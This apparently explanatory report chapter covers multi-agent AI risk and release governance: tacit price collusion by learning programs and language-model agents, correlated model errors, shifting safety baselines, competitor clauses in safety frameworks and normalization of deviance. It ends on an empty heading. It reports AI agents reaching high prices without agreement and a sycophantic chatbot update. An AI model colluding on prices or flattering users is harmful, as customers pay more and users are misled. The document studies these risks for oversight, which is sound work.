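Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. In her account, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that the whole system needs, even if no part breaks. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a sensor signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician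 follows it.

Perrow and Leveson disagree mainly about prevention. Perrow thinks accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, while Leveson thinks better design and control can prevent them. A reviewer who follows Perrow has reason to add delays and spare capacity, or to leave two systems unconnected. One who follows Leveson might write down a limit for the whole system and name someone to enforce it. Pricing programs fit Leveson's account better, because nothing breaks and usually nobody is responsible for the overall price level.

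### How pricing programs reach high prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar lamps that cost them £10 each. A shop's weekly sales are 100, minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price. (The numbers are invented, but the demand model comes from Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.)

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
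|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £40 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| £55 | £55 | £2,025 | £2,025 |
| £40 | £55 | £2,250 | £1,350 |

The competitive price is £40, because when both shops charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The shops earn the most together when both charge £55. If one of them then cuts its price to £40, it earns £225 more in the first week. But if the other shop responds by charging £40 from then on, the first shop earns £225 less in every later week than it would have at £55. The cut pays only if the shop values each week's profit less than half as much as the previous week's.

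Two managers who agreed to charge £55 would be breaking the law in most countries, but a learning program can arrive at a high price by trial and error. In one method, Q-learning, the program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged recently. It tries a price, records the profit and adjusts the estimate.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had pricing programs compete in a simulated market, and prices regularly settled above the competitive level. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that competition law generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear who is liable when no person intended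 to collude.

A shop could easily miss this by testing its program against a simulated rival with a fixed price. If the rival always charges £55, the most profitable response is £43.75, so the program would learn to undercut it and would appear to lower prices. High prices are not inevitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) in which the result depended on the program's design, especially on whether it also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned.

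### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it adjusted them. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available.

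Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because a local price war has ended. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

Adopting the software raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did, according to a 2020 version of the study. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of roughly 36% for markets with two or three stations.

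Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so a six-month trial would probably have missed the increase, even if it had covered both stations. Drivers would hardly have noticed it either. If a station had a margin of 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 28% rise in the margin would add about 2 cents to the price.

The study is strong evidence that the combination of programs raised margins. Stations without competitors did not gain, but they should have if the software helped any station set better prices. The evidence about how margins rose is weaker, because the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the programs. The delay would fit programs that learned gradually, but managers may also have needed a year to learn to use the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, write that adoption "may have softened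 competition".

### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets. Prices rose above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose.

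Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. An abstract of the paper for a 2025 American Economic Association conference session, *AI-Driven Market Dynamics*, stated that the agents "autonomously collude". A 2026 version refers instead to prices above the competitive level and lists concerns about price wars as a contributing factor.

Economists usually say that repeat competitors keep prices high because each can punish the other for a price cut. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised test of this explanation. Agents that kept the same competitor learned to charge higher prices than agents whose competitors kept changing, even where no agent could retaliate. An exploratory experiment found the same with language models whose instructions left out the competitor's price. So a tester who forces one agent to cut its price and sees no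 retaliation can't conclude that prices are competitive.

Keppo and colleagues respond that high prices harm customers regardless of how those prices arise. That seems right for a stage check, since the tester can measure prices much more reliably than the reasons for them.

Most experiments also use nearly identical agents, so they may be unrealistic. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents, most of which were instructed to maximise long-term profit ("patient" agents).

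| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
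| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers reduced the problem, as did having four or five competitors. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* found a similar pattern in simulated auctions, where language models reached high prices with few bidders and returned to competitive behaviour as the number grew.

A company that tunes its agents' instructions for profit could also plausibly make coordination more stable without intending to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with basic instructions priced erratically and coordinated only on average. After an automated process refined the instructions, the agents' prices became steadier, and the effect carried over to new markets.

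Keppo and colleagues note that researchers have little field data because companies only recently began using language models to set prices. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers should test for high prices, but researchers can't use them to predict how much prices will rise in a particular industry.

### The Flash Crash

Interactions between programs can also cause harm within minutes. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion.

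According to a joint report by two US regulators, a large investor's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This increased the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading then gave buyers time to return. US authorities later also blamed a trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, so the programs may not have been the only cause.

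This was much closer to the kind of accident Perrow described. Events followed one another too quickly for people to intervene, and a short delay helped. At the German stations, people had a year to intervene, but no sudden change drew attention to the problem. An automatic pause triggered by a 5% price move in five minutes would help in a crash, but a rise of 2 cents over many months would never trigger it.

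### Systems that share a model

Systems that rely on the same model or supplier can fail together even if they never exchange information. Suppose three lenders use AI to assess loans, and each wrongly rejects 10% of people who would repay. If the errors are independent, all three lenders reject 0.1% of those people, or 100 in every 100,000.

Now suppose the lenders share a model and half of each lender's errors come from a weakness in it. All three then wrongly reject the same 5,000 or so people in every 100,000. Each lender's own test still shows an error rate of 10%, so nobody sees that 50 times as many people can't get a loan from any of them.

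Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common even among different models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered a question incorrectly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only 33% of the time. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but the harm to a user is the same either way. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model often failed together, so an engineer can't work out the combined reliability of such agents, or of safeguards that share a model, by multiplying their separate failure rates.

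Buying from several suppliers should therefore help, but less than a buyer might hope. It can also cause misunderstandings, because agents from different organisations may use the same word, such as "deadline" or "authorised", in different senses without either side noticing.

### Choosing which combinations to test

A company with 20 approved systems has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 possible triples. At one working day per test, the pairs would take about nine months and the triples more than four years. Each update to one system would require retesting 19 pairs and 171 triples. If all 20 systems were updated as often as GPT-4o, about five times a year, the company would have to run about 1,900 pair retests a year.

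Testing systems in larger groups takes fewer tests, and 21 suitably arranged groups of four or five can include every pair exactly once. But the extra systems can hide a problem. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level and five priced only 3% above it, so a test of five could miss the higher prices that any two of them would set. Testing only pairs could also miss problems, since three agents priced 36% above the competitive level.

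It is usually better to map how the systems affect one another and test the connections that could do the most damage. Reid and colleagues identify several risk factors, three of which are easy to look for.

| Connection | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A shared resource | Several agents draw on one daily allowance of calls to an outside service | All the agents together, on a normal day and a very busy one |
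| A shared model | Eight systems use the same language model | The same inputs to all eight, counting the errors they have in common |
| One system's output feeds another | A chatbot passes travel requests to a booking agent | The whole chain, with a plausible error added at the start |

Eight systems that share a model make 28 pairs, but a company can check every pair for shared errors by giving all eight systems the same set of inputs. It should collect each system's answers without showing it the others', because language models tend to change their answers to match a majority. If the map shows that system A feeds B and B feeds C, the company should also test the three together.

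Chains of agents deserve particular attention because early errors can persist. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which agents planned, carried out and criticised work. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Shared resources can also cause problems, even when every agent does its job. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared fishery or pasture, although a sustainable strategy was available.

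### Running a test over many rounds

In their August 2026 guidance for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues from Australia's Gradient Institute recommend that a company assemble its agents as it will deploy them, in a sealed test environment, and let them interact over many rounds. They advise starting with a few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions, then making the test more realistic as the company's confidence in the safeguards grows.

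1. Set a limit for the whole system before the test, such as an average price no more than 5% above the competitive level. A limit on each shop's results would not do, because both shops profit from high prices.
2. Run each program against a simple simulated competitor, then run the two real programs together.
3. Plot the average price for each round. If it is still rising at the end, the test was too short.
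4. Repeat the test with a new competitor in every round. If prices are lower than with a fixed competitor, the continuing relationship is probably raising them.
5. Introduce faults, such as a delayed reply, a corrupted message or two contradictory results, and record whether the system contains the damage, spreads it or recovers.
6. Repeat the whole test many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results.

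By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 run in 100. Testing all 190 pairs this way would take 57,000 runs, which is another reason to test selected connections. Pan and colleagues add that a change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow may invalidate earlier evidence, so the company must retest the affected parts.

Tests become harder when the systems belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies in a shared marketplace agree to joint tests and that the marketplace provide the test environment. Their list of controls also includes delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and automatic pauses when many agents act in unison. A marketplace has to make such measures compulsory, because sellers have little reason to look for high prices that they profit from. The guidance leaves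 each organisation to decide which of these controls to use.

### What combined tests still miss

A company may not know about every system that interacts with its own, so the map of connections may be incomplete. If a customer starts using an AI agent to talk to the company's chatbot, the two form a multi-agent system that the company never approved or tested. Systems can also affect one another through data, such as when one model's output ends up in another's training set.

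Simulations can compress a year of pricing decisions into hours, but they can't reproduce how people respond over that year, as managers change the software's settings, customers switch shops, and new competitors open. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what companies can evaluate before release and what happens afterwards, partly because agents keep adapting to one another.

The individual approvals may also be unreliable. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in a similar order. A model that looks safe on one test may look unsafe on another, even before it runs alongside any other system.

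For price collusion, Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace also watch for sellers whose prices rise together. This is worth doing, but they are probably too confident that it would expose the problem, because prices also rise together when costs go up. Assad and colleagues could distinguish collusion from rising costs only by comparing markets in which no fuel station, one station or every station had adopted pricing software. A marketplace could make that comparison much easier by recording which pricing software each seller uses and when they adopted it.

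## Choosing what each new release is compared with

A tester can include the right systems, measure a harm accurately and still approve a new release because it is only slightly worse than the last one. The verdict depends on the baseline the company chose. If the company always compares a new release with the previous one, a series of acceptable changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

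### Shifting baselines

In a 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. Stocks have fallen further by the time the next generation starts work, and it takes that lower level as normal. Even if every scientist measures correctly, most of the loss is missing from the record. One of Pauly's examples was a fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin later disappeared from those waters.

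Pauly relied on anecdotes, but Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) later collected numbers by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best days. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

Staff change jobs and AI companies retire old models, so within a year or two there may be few reviewers who remember the earlier versions and nobody who can run them. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was sycophantic. If reviewers had used it as the baseline for the next update, its level of flattery would have counted as normal.

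### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose a company lets each new model raise the risk of some harm by up to 10% over the last model, and each release raises it by 8%. After n releases, the risk is 1.08^n times the original.

| Release | Risk compared with the original | Limit of 10% over the last model | Fixed ceiling of 25% over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 times | Passes | Passes |
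| 2 | 1.17 times | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 1.26 times | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 1.47 times | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 2.16 times | Passes | Fails |

The third release would exceed the ceiling, so the company has to reduce the risk before launching it. In practice, some releases raise the risk and others lower it. Under a fixed ceiling, a release that lowers the risk makes room for a later one that is slightly worse.

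A moving baseline is dangerous mainly when each new release is allowed to add some risk relative to it. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as an established use of relative risk. The GAMAB baseline also moves, but because the principle allows no added risk, the baseline should move only towards greater safety.

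A limit of zero is hard to enforce when measurements are noisy. If 0.15% of users have a crisis under the old version, a tester needs about 1.7 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 8% rise. If every release adds another 8% rise, comparing the tenth with the original takes only about 12,000 people in each group, because the difference is so much larger. A company that keeps the original version running can therefore detect a cumulative rise that it would probably have missed by comparing each release with the one before. The comparison will still miss any effect that the releases have had on everyone, including the people using the original.

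The ceiling in this example also limits only the risk per user. ChatGPT had about 2.4 times as many weekly users in September 2026 as in April 2025. If the risk per user had risen to 2.16 times its original level over that period, the number of people harmed would have risen about fivefold. If the risk had risen only to the ceiling, that number would still have tripled.

### The same problem in drug trials

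Medical statisticians call their version of this problem biocreep. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a drug company may run a non-inferiority trial instead. The trial has to show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin.

Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients, and a new drug may cure up to 5 percentage points fewer than the drug it is compared with. Five successive drugs, each 4 points worse than the one before, would cure 76%, 72%, 68%, 64% and 60%. If 60% of patients recover without treatment, the fifth drug is useless, although each drug was within the margin when compared with the one before.

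Drug trials have some protection against this. The whole confidence interval must lie within the margin, so a drug that really is 4 points worse will usually fail unless the trial is very large. It would need about 27,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. An AI company that blocks a release only after finding a statistically significant decline reverses the burden of proof, which makes smaller and noisier tests easier to pass. A reviewer can correct this by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval for the decline, not just the best estimate, to stay below the limit.

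The US Food and Drug Administration also expects the margin to reflect how much better than placebo the existing drug was in earlier trials, which makes placebo a fixed reference point for each comparison. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated long series of non-inferiority trials and found that biocreep was rare, except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next.

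That is fairly reassuring about medicines but less so about chatbots. Chatbots' users and uses keep changing, so the old version's effect is unlikely to stay constant, and most companies have no equivalent of the early placebo trials.

### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | It stays put, so small increases add up in plain view | It becomes harder to reconstruct, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI |
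| The developer's previous model | The company has the model and its data, and can run a direct comparison | Small declines compound |
| Competitors' models | The comparison reflects what people could do anyway | The least careful competitor can shift it, and outsiders know little about its safeguards |
| A fixed absolute limit | It addresses whether the total is acceptable | Rare catastrophes leave little data from which to estimate the total |

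The 25% ceiling is relative to the original model's risk, so if that model was already too risky, a new release can stay under the ceiling and still be too risky. An absolute limit would be something like "no more than one serious crisis caused per 100,000 users a year". For common harms, a company could at least try to estimate such a figure, though it would have to establish which crises the chatbot had caused.

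*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. The paper warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

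The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes developers using different baselines in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge what a model could do before safeguards, but could take competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. The Forum says small increases in risk from many models could compound into "risk creep", and it treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

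### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk, or added risk, is often the right thing to measure. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a new model for fraud, and an equally capable model is freely available. If 950 of them would switch to that model, refusing the release stops at most 50 of them, and everyone with an honest use for the new model loses it. A company that ignored alternatives would also have to count as a risk of its model every harmful fact that people can already find with a search engine.

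Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes a broader version of this argument. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a single company may be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules.

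These are good reasons for one company to consider what others are doing, but they do not establish that the resulting total harm is acceptable. The argument about fraud also depends on people seeking out the harmful capability, as a fraudster does when looking for the least guarded model. People don't look for the chatbot most likely to make them dependent. They mostly use the one they have, so this kind of harm grows with the number of users exposed to it.

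For most slow-onset harm to users, the availability of an equally harmful product is a poor excuse. Suppose two chatbots have 500 million users each. One causes a serious crisis in 10 users per million, or 5,000 people, and the other in 1 per million, or 500 people. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards to match its competitor, the total rises from 5,500 to 10,000. Yet a reviewer who compared the relaxed chatbot with its competitor would find no added risk. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that give bad health advice or assist suicide attempts.

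### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. These clauses show how companies write a moving baseline into their frameworks, though most concern severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so they do not directly permit a company to make its chatbot more addictive.

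| Developer | Date of text | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Going ahead partly because its own contribution to risk is small, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Adjusting security if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
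| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as below the critical threshold unless the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considering what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counting only help beyond public research and existing tools |

The last four rows give the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025. They say it is unclear how Meta applies its test. Taken literally, the test means that if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model meets the threshold, because an attacker could have used the other one.

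OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI still linked to this version of the framework when it classified Astra. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

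Anthropic's policy has changed more. The May 2025 version said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It has since removed both this exception and the unconditional commitment it applied to.

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must explain how competitors' models affected its reasoning if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. The policy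 also commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Before relaxing its safeguards on these grounds, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model definitely required the stronger protections it applied. Competitors' safeguards are even harder to judge because companies keep some of them secret. If a company had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, it would get all three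 right only about half the time.

Even for deliberate misuse, the final judgement holds only if criminals know about the less protected model and can switch to it easily. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely because models often have complementary strengths.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer does restrain it, but ties its minimum standard to the least careful competitor. GAMAB instead compares a new system with the state of the art. Under OpenAI's rule, a company cannot lead a decline in standards, but it can follow one by staying slightly above the lowest level as it falls. Williams and colleagues think such a decline could happen suddenly, if one defector prompts many others to relax their safeguards, or through small changes that go unnoticed.

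### Smaller steps and more developers

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects more generally to judging releases by their marginal risk. One of his arguments is that a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps. If the company in the earlier example tightened its limit from 10% to 1%, a release that adds 8% would fail. But the developer could split it into eight releases that each add about 0.97%, and all eight would pass while still adding 8% in total.

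This objection is right about any test that combines a moving baseline with an allowance for each release. A yearly limit would prevent the splitting, but at 10% a year the risk would still double in a little over seven years. The objection does not apply when marginal risk is measured from a fixed point, because eight small steps use up as much of a 25% ceiling as one large step of the same total size.

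Krueger also argues that risk grows faster when many developers add to it. If one company raises the total risk by 1% a month, the risk is about 13% higher after a year. If ten companies each do so, it is 3.3 times as high, even though each company could truthfully report every month that it had added only 1%.

How far this holds depends on the harm. The tenth company to offer the same hacking tool probably adds much less than the first, because most criminals already have access to one. Harms to each company's own users do add up, and so do small independent chances of an accident. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is almost 3%. But the developers use similar technology, so their risks are probably not independent, and the true figure may be lower.

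Marginal risk becomes misleading when the individual risks are large. If each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the first raises the total chance from zero to 80%, the second to 96% and the third to 99.2%. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points because disaster was already almost certain. With this calculation, a company could justify its release more easily as the situation got worse.

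A reviewer can allow for this by recording, for every release, the change from the previous model, the change from a fixed reference version and the estimated number of people affected. The company should choose the reference version and the ceiling before the series begins, and keep the reference version in working order. A competitor's behaviour may still be a reason to launch, but the release should count towards the running total. Anthropic's current policy requires disclosure of absolute risk, but it sets no level of total risk at which competitors' behaviour stops being a reason to launch.

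No single company can enforce a ceiling for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, partly so that careful companies do not fall behind. The company acknowledged that its own pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common thresholds would weaken the case for competitor clauses, as long as they do not move each time a developer reaches one.

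## Keeping release limits from loosening through repeated exceptions

Even a fixed limit can stop working if a company keeps making exceptions to it. If the limit is 1% and a team launches an urgent release at 1.2% without anything bad happening, the next team can ask for 1.4%, which is only slightly worse than the last accepted release. After several more requests, the written limit is still 1%, but nobody expects a release to meet it.

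The loosening of limits through repeated exceptions is called normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the term in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### How NASA came to expect the damage

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Under the original design, the gas should never have damaged the rings. NASA's view of the damage changed in four steps.

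1. Engineers observed erosion on O-rings from returning flights, which violated the design specification.
2. They explained it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate some erosion because a second O-ring would hold if the first failed.
3. Managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle kept flying while engineers made small repairs. They added heat-resistant putty, for example, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.
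4. Everyone came to expect erosion, and took new cases as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

Engineers then widened the range they considered normal to include worse damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the loss of a second shuttle (2003) compares this range to an elastic waistband.

The warnings were hard to interpret at the time because, as Vaughan describes them in *System Effects*, they were mixed, weak or routine. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return. A year later the forecast was below freezing. Engineers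 at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching, but they had no test data to support their case, and managers overruled them.

This happened without anyone having to break a rule. Each flight went through a four-level formal review, and Vaughan found that staff who had followed every procedure believed they had done everything possible for safety. Senior managers knew about the erosion, but they relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was. NASA also stopped flights for problems it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct.

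NASA later repeated this pattern, which suggests that it is more than a product of hindsight. Foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on flight after flight, and the agency came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia. NASA had changed its leaders in the 17 years since the Challenger accident, so a few careless managers are a poor explanation for both.

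### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7% per flight

Even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to bring the upper limit on that risk down to 1%.

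Even this calculation is too favorable, because it assumes every flight carried the same risk. Flights in warm weather provided little evidence about the risk of launching in freezing weather. AI companies change the conditions more than NASA did, since each model is more capable than the last and people use it for more things. A company that has launched ten models without a catastrophe has ruled out only a risk above about 26% per launch, and only for launches like those ten.

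Slow-onset harm also makes it unclear when a launch counts as a success. Margins at the German petrol stations took about a year to rise, so a manager who reviewed the release after six months would have recorded no problems and could have cited it to justify the next exception.

### From NASA to AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same four pressures that preceded the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. They base some of their claims on evidence about the companies and others mainly on the resemblance to those accidents.

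| Mechanism | In earlier disasters | Evidence about AI companies | What rests mainly on analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Strong competition, and researchers who resigned saying that products came before safety | That people who urge caution usually bear the burden of proof |
| False assurance from success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Models that did well on benchmarks but had faults the benchmarks could not detect; some accounts by former staff | That past launches are why companies relax their standards |
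| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally and did not report them systematically | Mostly accounts by former staff | That warnings regularly fail to reach the people who approve launches |
| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the US aviation regulator | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | That this will end in a comparable failure |

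The evidence of weak oversight is the strongest, because the frameworks are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The scores reflect only what the documents say, so a company may have auditors it does not mention.

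The claim about the burden of proof has less support. Barkett and colleagues largely cite general works on AI races, published from 2014 to 2018. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is better evidence, but it is only one launch. The company released the update because its metrics were good, even though some expert testers were uneasy.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that AI companies know far more about the risk of drifting than NASA or Boeing did. Because they chose three disasters, their cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They suggest looking at when a company revises its safety framework to tell whether it is drifting or learning. A learning company should make changes after new safety findings, and a drifting one after moves by its competitors.

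### What changes when companies revise their frameworks

Nobody has yet run that test in full, but Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did much of the preliminary work by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what had to follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

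Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, an account had to make clear both what kind of commitment had changed and in which direction, and the accounts failed to do this for 252 changes (64%). Under a lenient standard, a mention in general terms was enough, and the accounts omitted 118 changes (30%).

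Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks have not simply been shrinking. If additions count as changes, weakenings make up just under half of the total. But the companies were less open about weakenings, leaving 70% of them unidentified under the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

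A small change in wording can loosen a release limit. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research used to refer to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It now reads "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Without the number and the fixed baseline, a reviewer would find it much harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

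The study has serious limits. Zhu is its only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, they largely agreed with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

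Most of that disagreement was about the line between full and partial announcement, so the 30% figure is probably more dependable than the 64%. The 64% also falls to 49% if whole sections are counted instead of single commitments. The 75% falls to 70% without the commitments that became stricter in one way and looser in another, which Zhu counted as weakened. None of this would reverse the findings, but they concern the wording of frameworks, not what companies do. A weaker commitment may also be the right one if the company has learned that the old safeguard did not work.

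### The record of 2026

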